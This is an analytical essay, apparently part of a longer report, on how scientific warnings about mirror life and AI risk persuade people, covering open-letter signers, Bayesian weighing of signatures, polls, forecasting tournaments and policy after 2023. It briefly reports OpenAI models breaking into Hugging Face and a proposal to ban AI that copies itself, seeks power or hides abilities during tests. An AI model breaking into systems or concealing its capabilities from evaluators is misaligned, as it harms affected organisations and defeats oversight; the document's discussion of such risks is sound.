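Having a specific mechanism clearly helped the mirror-life warning persuade scientists, since Szostak and Hand each conceded a particular step. But the flu warning had a better-established mechanism, and nobody understood it better than Fouchier and Kawaoka. They disputed how often accidents happen, which can't be settled by explaining mutations. The scientists who warned about mirror life avoided much of that dispute by arguing that even perfect containment would not help once others could copy the organism without containment.

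Who signed the warnings explains less about the different responses than it seems to. Relman and Inglesby signed both the Cambridge statement in 2014 and the *Science* article ten years later. They did not persuade the flu researchers, but they were part of a group that persuaded the mirror-life builders. One difference was how the case was made. In 2014 the two sides issued rival public statements, so anyone who then changed their mind would have had to do so in front of opponents. Glass heard the case at his own institute, from two visitors who went through the arguments and counterarguments with him.

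The technical report lets outsiders check the reasoning, and it gave the UN and WHO something to cite. It can't have persuaded people like Glass and Adamala, who were convinced before they helped write it. The effort to refute the claim probably did more to convince them. The 2015 flu assessment was even longer, at a thousand pages, and it did not end the dispute over flu research.

The explanation that best fits the three cases is how much researchers would have had to give up by stopping. Flu researchers had laboratories, grants and students committed to experiments that they believed would save lives. Few geneticists wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in 2015, and agreement not to do so came quickly. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, chemistry could already supply most of the useful molecules, and the scientists warning about mirror bacteria asked for no new limits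 on most synthetic cell research. That research has continued, and in 2026 scientists at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell with natural handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

The ribosome dispute supports the same conclusion, because everyone in it can consult the same report and is considering the same mechanism. They disagree about the one component that somebody has a good reason to want now. This does not prove that Zhu's interest shapes his judgment, since he may be right about the gap between a ribosome and a cell. Glass and Adamala also gave up a goal they had cared about, so having little to lose cannot fully explain the agreement.

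The embryo case also shows that an easy consensus does little to stop someone who breaks it. Nearly every geneticist agreed in 2015, but one ambitious man, He Jiankui, broke the agreement. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons somebody might do the same with mirror life: they may reject the science, trust their own containment or want a weapon. He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic and reagents that many laboratories buy, whereas a mirror bacterium would take large investments and major technical advances, which gives other people much longer to notice. Church is less comfortable about this, and told Harvard Magazine, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from what scientists have published.

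## What a signature says about the signer, and what it achieves

The biologists who warned about mirror life wrote the warning themselves, after spending years looking for mistakes in it. Most people who endorse a warning about AI sign a text that somebody else wrote. Campaigners and reporters tend to assume that the signers believe the text, and that a long list of names will lead companies and governments to act. Two students checked the first assumption in 2023 by asking early signers of the best-known appeal why they had signed. The second assumption is harder to check, because AI was advancing fast and governments might have acted anyway.

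### Why people signed the pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It had collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and technologists in the weeks before, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). More than 50,000 people signed within two months.

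The students emailed 143 people: the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer at MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

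They had other reasons for signing. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, wanted to get regulators' attention. Most interviewees worried about things that had already begun, such as misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Some did fear extinction. The programmer James Koppel thought even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

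Baeza-Yates signed partly because he expected the other signers to give the letter some public impact. A few famous signers can attract others in this way, so the length of a list depends partly on who signed first.

This sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such attitudes were. Nobody knows what the other 106 people thought, and if they all feared extinction, they would easily outnumber the doubters. At least one interviewee, a retired Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, after weeks of public criticism that may have led some signers to distance themselves from the letter. Nearly all the participants worked on AI or technology, so the study is only indirect evidence about physicists and economists. But one signer like Vardi is enough to show that not everyone who signs a letter agrees with its text. The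 students are also unlikely to have misquoted the interviewees, because they had them approve what they wrote about them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed the letter. He had doubted the warnings about AI in 2015, and in 2017 he predicted that automation would make a class of people unemployable. His signature could equally reflect a change of mind about superintelligence or a worry about jobs.

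### A mathematician who mostly agreed and did not sign

More than 3,000 people have signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, attended the workshop that led to it, but explained in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he had not signed, mainly because it made several assertions and recommendations with more confidence than he had, rather than because he disagreed with them.

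Gowers agreed with almost all of the eleven recommendations for individual mathematicians, but doubted the one saying that credit should always go to humans. An OpenAI model had solved Paul Erdős's 1946 geometry problem, nobody had credited a human with the solution, and Gowers thought that was right. He also questioned the advice that authors should be able to keep their papers out of AI training, since mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their work. He would not be sorry if a flood of AI papers brought down the current journal system, which the declaration defends.

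Gowers is worried about AI, although his name is not on the list. His main fear is that AI will destroy mathematical culture, and he explained it with a thought experiment. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the books and papers would survive, but reviving the subject would take decades because nobody would know what to do with them. AI could have much the same effect more slowly if people no longer saw a reason to spend years learning mathematics.

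A list of signers can therefore include people who disagree with the text and leave out people who mostly agree with it. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Gowers applied a stricter standard and did not want to put his name to claims he was unsure of.

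### How wording trades content for names

The choice of standard makes a large difference to what a signature tells a reader. Suppose that an appeal contains ten claims, that each is acceptable to 80 percent of the people invited, and that their opinions on the ten are independent. If everybody is as strict as Gowers and signs only when they accept every claim, the share who sign is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

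and every signer believes all ten claims. If everybody instead signs when they accept six or more, about 97 percent sign. The chance that one of these signers accepts any particular claim is

0.8 × 0.980 / 0.967 ≈ 0.81,

where 0.980 is the chance that somebody who accepts that claim also accepts at least five of the other nine, and 0.967 is the share who sign. Before seeing the signature, a reader would have said 80 percent. The signature has added almost nothing about that claim.

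Opinions about AI are correlated, since a person who fears loss of control probably also favors strict testing. Readers can therefore learn more from real signatures than from those in the example. But the example shows why thousands of names on a long text are decent evidence of a general mood and poor evidence of support for any one line.

Organizers who want many names can remove most of what people might object to. Koppel thought the pause letter's aim was to get as many people on board as possible "with some common ground", and the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, published two months later, took this approach much further. It makes a single claim, so its signers are much less likely to disagree with most of it. But it leaves so much open that Martin Rees could sign it despite being skeptical of an AI takeover. Readers can be surer what signers of a short text accept,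 but those signers have accepted less. Organizers could partly avoid this trade-off by letting signers mark which claims they support, although partial support would make a worse headline.

### False names

A name on an online list does not even show that the person signed unless somebody checks it. In its first days, the pause letter's list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He announced that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. The institute then temporarily stopped displaying new names so that its staff could catch up on checking them.

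The Future of Life Institute now verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the names it publishes. It calls a signature "verified" only after a further step, such as contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration. These checks can establish who signed, but they would not have caught the signer who had not finished reading the text.

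### What a book blurb asserts

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everybody on Earth will die. This is a much stronger claim than any of the collective appeals make. The publisher printed praise from well-known people, including scientists outside AI research. Ben Bernanke, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics, recommended the book and called it a clear and compelling account of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose". The geneticist George Church praised its insights and storytelling, and wrote that people can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing everyone.

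Bernanke says in his blurb that there are such risks and that the book explains them well, which somebody who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could also have written. Church went further by treating extinction as something that has to be prevented, but he gave no probability either. Neither of them said that the claim in the title is true, or that governments should adopt the book's remedy, an international halt. Publishers ask people who are likely to be friendly and print only the friendly answers, so the blurbs can't show how many scientists read the book and were unconvinced.

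A blurb is a symbolic endorsement meant to get people to read the book, whose argument must then persuade them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Soares co-wrote, gives some idea of how persuasive that argument is. In March 2026, 89 people filled in the same survey before and after a Harvard event about the book, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it.

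The attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than the general public, and there was no comparison group. The survey is still useful for comparing newcomers with experts. Newcomers may have been hearing a strong argument for the first time, or they may have lacked the knowledge to resist a weak one, and the results fit both explanations. Most scientists outside AI research who are approached about AI risk are probably closer to the newcomers.

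### Whether an expert's word persuades the public

Nobody seems to have tested whether a famous physicist's or economist's name makes the AI warning more convincing. The closest tests concern experts in general or company heads, and the results are not encouraging for people who collect signatures.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a casual poll by the research group AI Impacts. About 500 Americans in the main round estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising the estimates. One commenter pointed out a likely reason, which is that the argument included the experts' estimate of around 5 percent. Participants had started at an average of 24 percent and a median of 11, so the experts' figure was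 lower than many of their own. The answers were also noisy. One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI would contribute a lot to music, and people rated it the third most compelling. The poll is therefore weak evidence that expert opinion fails to persuade, but it does show that an expert warning can reassure people who expected worse.

In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions as they heard a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced these names with the story of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, which most participants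 had not heard before. Both groups then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so it can't attribute the whole difference to the break-in. Participants may also have distrusted the three men for reasons that do not apply to a cosmologist with no commercial interest in AI.

Agreement among scientists sometimes changes public opinion. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus made people more aware of it, which indirectly increased their support for AI research. But these messages were about AI's benefits, and scientists have no comparable consensus on extinction.

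The public mostly accepts the extinction warning in the abstract. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement and 26 percent disagreed. Of those who explained their disagreement, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 8.8 percent thought people would keep it under control. Agreeing in a poll takes no effort, though, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both the pause letter and the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. The paper also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children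 the strongest.

Trippenbach and two of the three co-authors work for campaigning or policy organizations and wanted to know which message to use. So they measured what mobilizes people, which may differ from what people believe. Their work also predates the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in gave campaigners the concrete event they had said the extinction warning lacked.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

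Many critics of the 2023 appeals thought the appeals would do harm by drawing attention away from problems that AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

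The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Throughout, people were more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The only result that pointed toward distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three of them would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the drop was of borderline significance. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

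This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms. It doesn't show what happens to a government's agenda or a foundation's budget, where money for one problem may come at the expense of another, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the distraction claim largely unsupported in politics too, since attention to present problems had not fallen and had in some cases grown. The warnings may have drawn people into the subject, or people may have paid attention simply because AI was so widely discussed.

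### What an endorsement can cost

Scientists who endorse a cause also risk losing some of the trust that gives their endorsement value. The best experiment on this concerns party politics. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020, as did 81 American Nobel laureates that year. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement by *Nature*, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

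Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, which are very large effects for a short message. When Zhang offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell slightly, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters trusted the journal a little more or about the same, and almost nobody changed their opinion of either candidate.

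The endorsement therefore gained Biden no detectable support and drove readers away from the journal at a time when its information could have saved lives. The damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anybody. Zhang cautioned that the experiment shows what such an endorsement can do, not how this one affected the public. Nobody followed up to see how long the effect lasted.

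Unlike a political endorsement, a warning about AI does not tell people how to vote. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, based on surveys from 2024 and 2025, found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, but their views of AI scientists are less divided along political lines. An eminent scientist who signs a warning about AI today probably loses little credibility. That would change if regulating AI became one party's cause. A scientist who had never taken a public position before might then lose the most, if Zhang's result about unexpected endorsements also applies to warnings.

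### What followed the appeals of 2023

No major laboratory announced a pause after the letter of March 2023, and the proposed six months had run out by late September. Musk, the most famous signer, founded an AI company that year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticized the letter, so there is little reason to think it was the cause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, told the MIT students that it was impossible to know whether companies had slowed down, but that he thought they had. It is hard to establish the effect of any appeal because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

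Governments took more interest. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, people had discussed extinction in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Britain announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the one-sentence statement came out. The statement did not introduce the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to the subject, because he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The pause letter may have helped to introduce him to it. However, the success of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 had alarmed politicians and scientists at the same time, and would probably have led to some official response without any letter.

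The statement's influence is easiest to trace in the words people used. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement in a speech to the European Parliament. The EU had been working on its AI law since 2021, so the quotation shows that the statement gave her something to cite, but not that it changed the law.

At Bletchley 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits included Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) concludes that the series still relies on informal structures and on whatever agenda the host prefers, which limits its long-term effect on policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and President Trump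 cancelled the order in January 2025. Even if the appeals deserve much of the credit for the activity in 2023, little of it was binding and some of it did not last.

### The Red Lines deadline

The success of the Global Call for AI Red Lines is easier to judge, because in September 2025 its signers asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Transformer predicted at the time that American opposition would make this very difficult, and by early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable ends almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

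The closest thing to a result came on 21 September 2026, when 22 political leaders issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The leaders want companies to test advanced models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds of capability. This is close to a red line, but the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

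The two organizers, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway, asked for less in order to gain more signatures, as scientists who draft open letters do. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that they chose not to ask for any slowdown and left the form of the institution open, so as not to lose countries wary of the UN. Even so, neither the United States nor China signed. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

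The leaders' call came a year after the Red Lines campaign began, but only about two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. Their text mentions the break-in, along with warnings from scientists and technology executives. The break-in explains the timing much better than the campaign does, but the campaign may have had more influence on what the leaders asked for. Two weeks before the call, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, argued for common safety limits on AI, which Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) described with the campaign's phrase.

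However, even the phrase did not originate with the campaign. In 2024 another group of scientists, some of whom later signed the Red Lines call, proposed bans on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities during tests. When politicians suddenly needed a response to the break-in two years later, they could borrow from that list. An appeal probably has its best chance of affecting policy in this way, though nobody can tell from the record how different the leaders' call would have been without it.

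## Whether eminence outside a field is evidence about its dangers

An appeal can influence governments whether or not it is true. Most people who want to know whether it is true can't judge the technical claims, so they have to decide how far the names should persuade them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied a general form of this problem: how can somebody who knows little about a subject reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it? He listed five kinds of evidence that such a person might use:

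- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- the number of other experts who agree with each side
- other experts' opinion of the two, including the degrees and prizes they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's record of being right

People disagree about whether winning a Nobel Prize in physics is a reason to trust someone's views on AI.

### The case for outsiders and the charge of trespassing

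Three common arguments for listening to eminent outsiders are that they have shown they reason unusually well, that they do not work for the companies that sell AI, and that they have reputations to lose if they back a foolish cause.

Independence from the industry is the most solid of the three. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. An employee whose shares depend on AI has a similar reason to find it safe, which a cosmologist lacks. This is a good reason to discount reassurance from the industry, but it does not help a reader choose between a cosmologist and an independent professor of computer science.

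The argument that signers risk their reputations is weaker. A scientist who predicted that superintelligence would arrive in a particular year would risk embarrassment, but the collective appeals give no dates or probabilities for a disaster, so hardly any event could prove a signer wrong. Signers also couldn't gain reputation from being right about human extinction, because nobody would be left to credit them.

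*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) gives reasons to doubt that eminence in one field is evidence of good judgment in another. It defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where they are not. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefits. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin pills paid for his campaign. His great ability and the risk to his reputation did not prevent the mistake.

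In Ballantyne's view, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. People who realize they lack either should become less confident, unless they have a good defense, such as knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own field's evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Machine learning is obviously relevant to how AI systems behave, so a physicist can't use the first defense. Stephen Hawking and his co-authors could use the second for their 2014 claim about physical law, but physics settles little else about AI. The case for outsiders therefore depends mostly on whether their skills carry over.

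Psychologists have found that skills learned on one task sometimes carry over to another. In one experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, because the new task had the same structure as the old one. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling snacks in the street often could not solve similar problems on paper. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number.

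Physicists who discuss AI use some calculations that are more relevant to its dangers than others. David Gross's half-life of civilization applies to AI because the arithmetic of rare disasters is the same for every danger. Krauss's estimate that a thinking machine as energy-efficient as a brain is 120 years away is less relevant, because a machine could be dangerous without being that efficient.

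Ballantyne also allows experts to make conditional claims that depend on another field. A physicist can competently say that if AI systems are likely to acquire dangerous goals, nobody should build one that people can't stop. Specialists then have to judge whether AI systems are likely to acquire such goals. Much of what outside scientists have signed can be defended as a conditional claim, although few signers put it that way.

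Other writers think the charge of trespassing is too broad. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize, but that they need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. The economist Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise.

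Smith's question matters for AI because no single profession is expert on whether AI could end humanity. The answer depends on machine learning, economics, war and the philosophy of goals. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" and thinks that specialists from any one of the contributing fields are usually trespassing when they answer confidently. This applies to AI researchers too. He suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they should never do it alone. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, wrote about extinction with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher.

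### How much a signature should change a reader's mind

A signature is a piece of evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong it is. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes's rule then gives

odds afterward = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If a scientist is equally likely to sign a sound warning and an unsound one, the signature is not evidence that the warning is sound, however famous the scientist is.

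Here is an example with invented numbers. Campaigners invite 100 laureates to sign a warning. Each laureate signs with probability 12 percent if the warning is sound and 8 percent if it is not, and they decide independently. The two figures are close because people sign for many reasons besides believing the text. Ten laureates sign. Each signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.12/0.08 = 1.5, so a reader who considers only the ten names will calculate

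1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

A reader who had given the warning one chance in ten of being sound would now put it at about 87 percent. But 90 laureates did not sign, and each of them is slightly more likely to hold back if the warning is unsound. The ratio for each is 0.88/0.92, or about 0.957. Including them gives

1.5¹⁰ × (0.88/0.92)⁹⁰ ≈ 57.7 × 0.0183 ≈ 1.06.

The ten signatures should raise the reader's estimate that the warning is sound only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent, because a sound warning would attract 12 signatures on average and an unsound one 8, and ten is halfway between. Twelve signatures would have been about 2.6 times as likely if the warning were sound as if it were unsound. For eight signatures the ratio would have been about 0.43, which is evidence against the warning, although campaigners could still have advertised the support of eight Nobel laureates.

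Readers of real appeals can rarely work out what share of the people invited agreed to sign, because organizers publish the signers' names but seldom say how many people they asked. Laureates who were never asked provide no evidence either way, so the ten who signed the call for red lines on AI would be impressive if the campaign had approached 15 laureates and much less so if it had approached 200.

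### When agreement adds nothing

The laureates in the example made up their minds independently, which real signers seldom do. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a reader has counted the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no further evidence, even if there are thousands of them.

Goldman then proves a more surprising result. Suppose that an expert, X, accepts a hypothesis, H. If a second expert, Y, also accepts it, that adds evidence for H only if

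P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is false).

Y's agreement with X is extra evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. Even if Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, the agreement adds no evidence if Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong. Y needs some chance of catching X's mistakes, for example by collecting separate evidence or by checking X's reasoning for objections that X missed.

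A reader therefore needs to know whether a scientist has assessed the danger independently, as well as whether they are independent of the AI industry. A cosmologist who has no money in AI but took Max Tegmark's word for the danger adds nothing to Tegmark's opinion. The biologists who spent months trying to refute the mirror-life warning before endorsing it come much closer to meeting Goldman's condition.

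In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) noted that the media were focusing on Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and pointed instead to the writer Scott Alexander's review of prominent AI researchers' opinions. According to Alexander, the worried researchers and the skeptics largely agreed that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. These researchers knew the technology at first hand, so readers who wanted to check Hawking's opinion could learn more from them than from another physicist.

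A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much shared influences reduce the value of a long list. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that they are equally reliable, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0, all n count in full. If r is 1, they count as one person. Ten signers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. More names hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, so a million signers with the same correlation would still count as fewer than two.

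The formula is for numerical estimates, but a signature is a yes-or-no decision. Nobody seems to have measured r for any of the appeals, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But even if r is only 0.1, a thousand signers count as about ten independent ones. Campaigners who want their list to be good evidence would gain more from a few signers who came to the same worry by different routes than from another thousand names.

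### What laureates said in a poll

A poll can reach people who would never sign an appeal, and it lets them name other dangers. For *Do great minds think alike?* (2017), Times Higher Education and the organizers of the Lindau meetings surveyed 50 of the roughly 235 living Nobel laureates in science, medicine and economics. When asked for the biggest threat to humankind, one in three named environmental problems such as climate change and overpopulation, and 23 percent named nuclear war. Two laureates (4 percent) named AI, and two named Donald Trump. Some gave more than one answer.

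By then Hawking's warning was three years old and had been widely publicized, so most of the 50 had probably heard it. But people can take a danger seriously without thinking it the biggest. One laureate who was hopeful about the future still listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war among "low probability but quite existential threats". The 50 who answered may also have differed from the 185 or so who did not.

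Almost three quarters thought it unlikely or impossible that AI and robotics would reduce the need for human researchers. One said that AI had shown little ability to be creative or ask new questions. The astrophysicist Brian Schmidt expected scientists to add AI to their own skills, though he joked that a truly advanced intelligence might leave people free to enjoy the beach, or overrun by their "new self-created masters". Those answers look much less likely to be right since the Navier–Stokes result.

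John Mather also took part in the poll. His comments in 2017 were about climate change and terrorists getting nuclear weapons, but in 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as AI improved, or he may have worried about AI all along but thought other dangers more urgent. The poll is therefore a poor guide to what laureates think in 2026. Repeating it would be more informative than another open letter.

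### Whether knowing the arguments goes with concern

Many AI researchers do not know the arguments about extinction either, which weakens the case for deferring to them instead of the laureates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.

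The people who knew the safety literature were more worried. Field asked respondents whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who did, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were also more likely to reject the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

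Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the safety terms and were worried, so they would have produced some correlation between familiarity and worry even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to respond.

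Field also ran a small experiment that avoided self-selection by giving each participant a random passage to read: one by Stuart Russell, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change could easily have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether understanding an argument changes minds.

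Unfamiliarity with the literature did not make most respondents dismissive. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were overstated. A laureate who signs a statement after reading one email probably knows less than these respondents about both AI and the arguments about its risks.

### Four months of argument

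In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people who know different things would come to agree if they had time to explain their views to each other. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters are useful for testing whether good general reasoners can judge a subject outside their own field, because they had demonstrated their skill at prediction, which most laureates have not.

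The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports forecasts by experts and superforecasters, who discussed them from June to October, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by then at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

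Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. If everybody had weighed evidence by its likelihood ratio, sharing it should have brought their views closer together. Karger and colleagues think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

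The format was part of the reason. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and one participant complained that written comments were a poor way to explore complicated disagreements. The experts were also not independent of one another. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

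By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do on particular tests. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

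A reader can use likelihood ratios to decide which group to trust about AI's progress. The Olympiad result favors the experts by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but this makes the same mistake as counting every signature separately. All four results happened largely because AI improved faster than people expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them.

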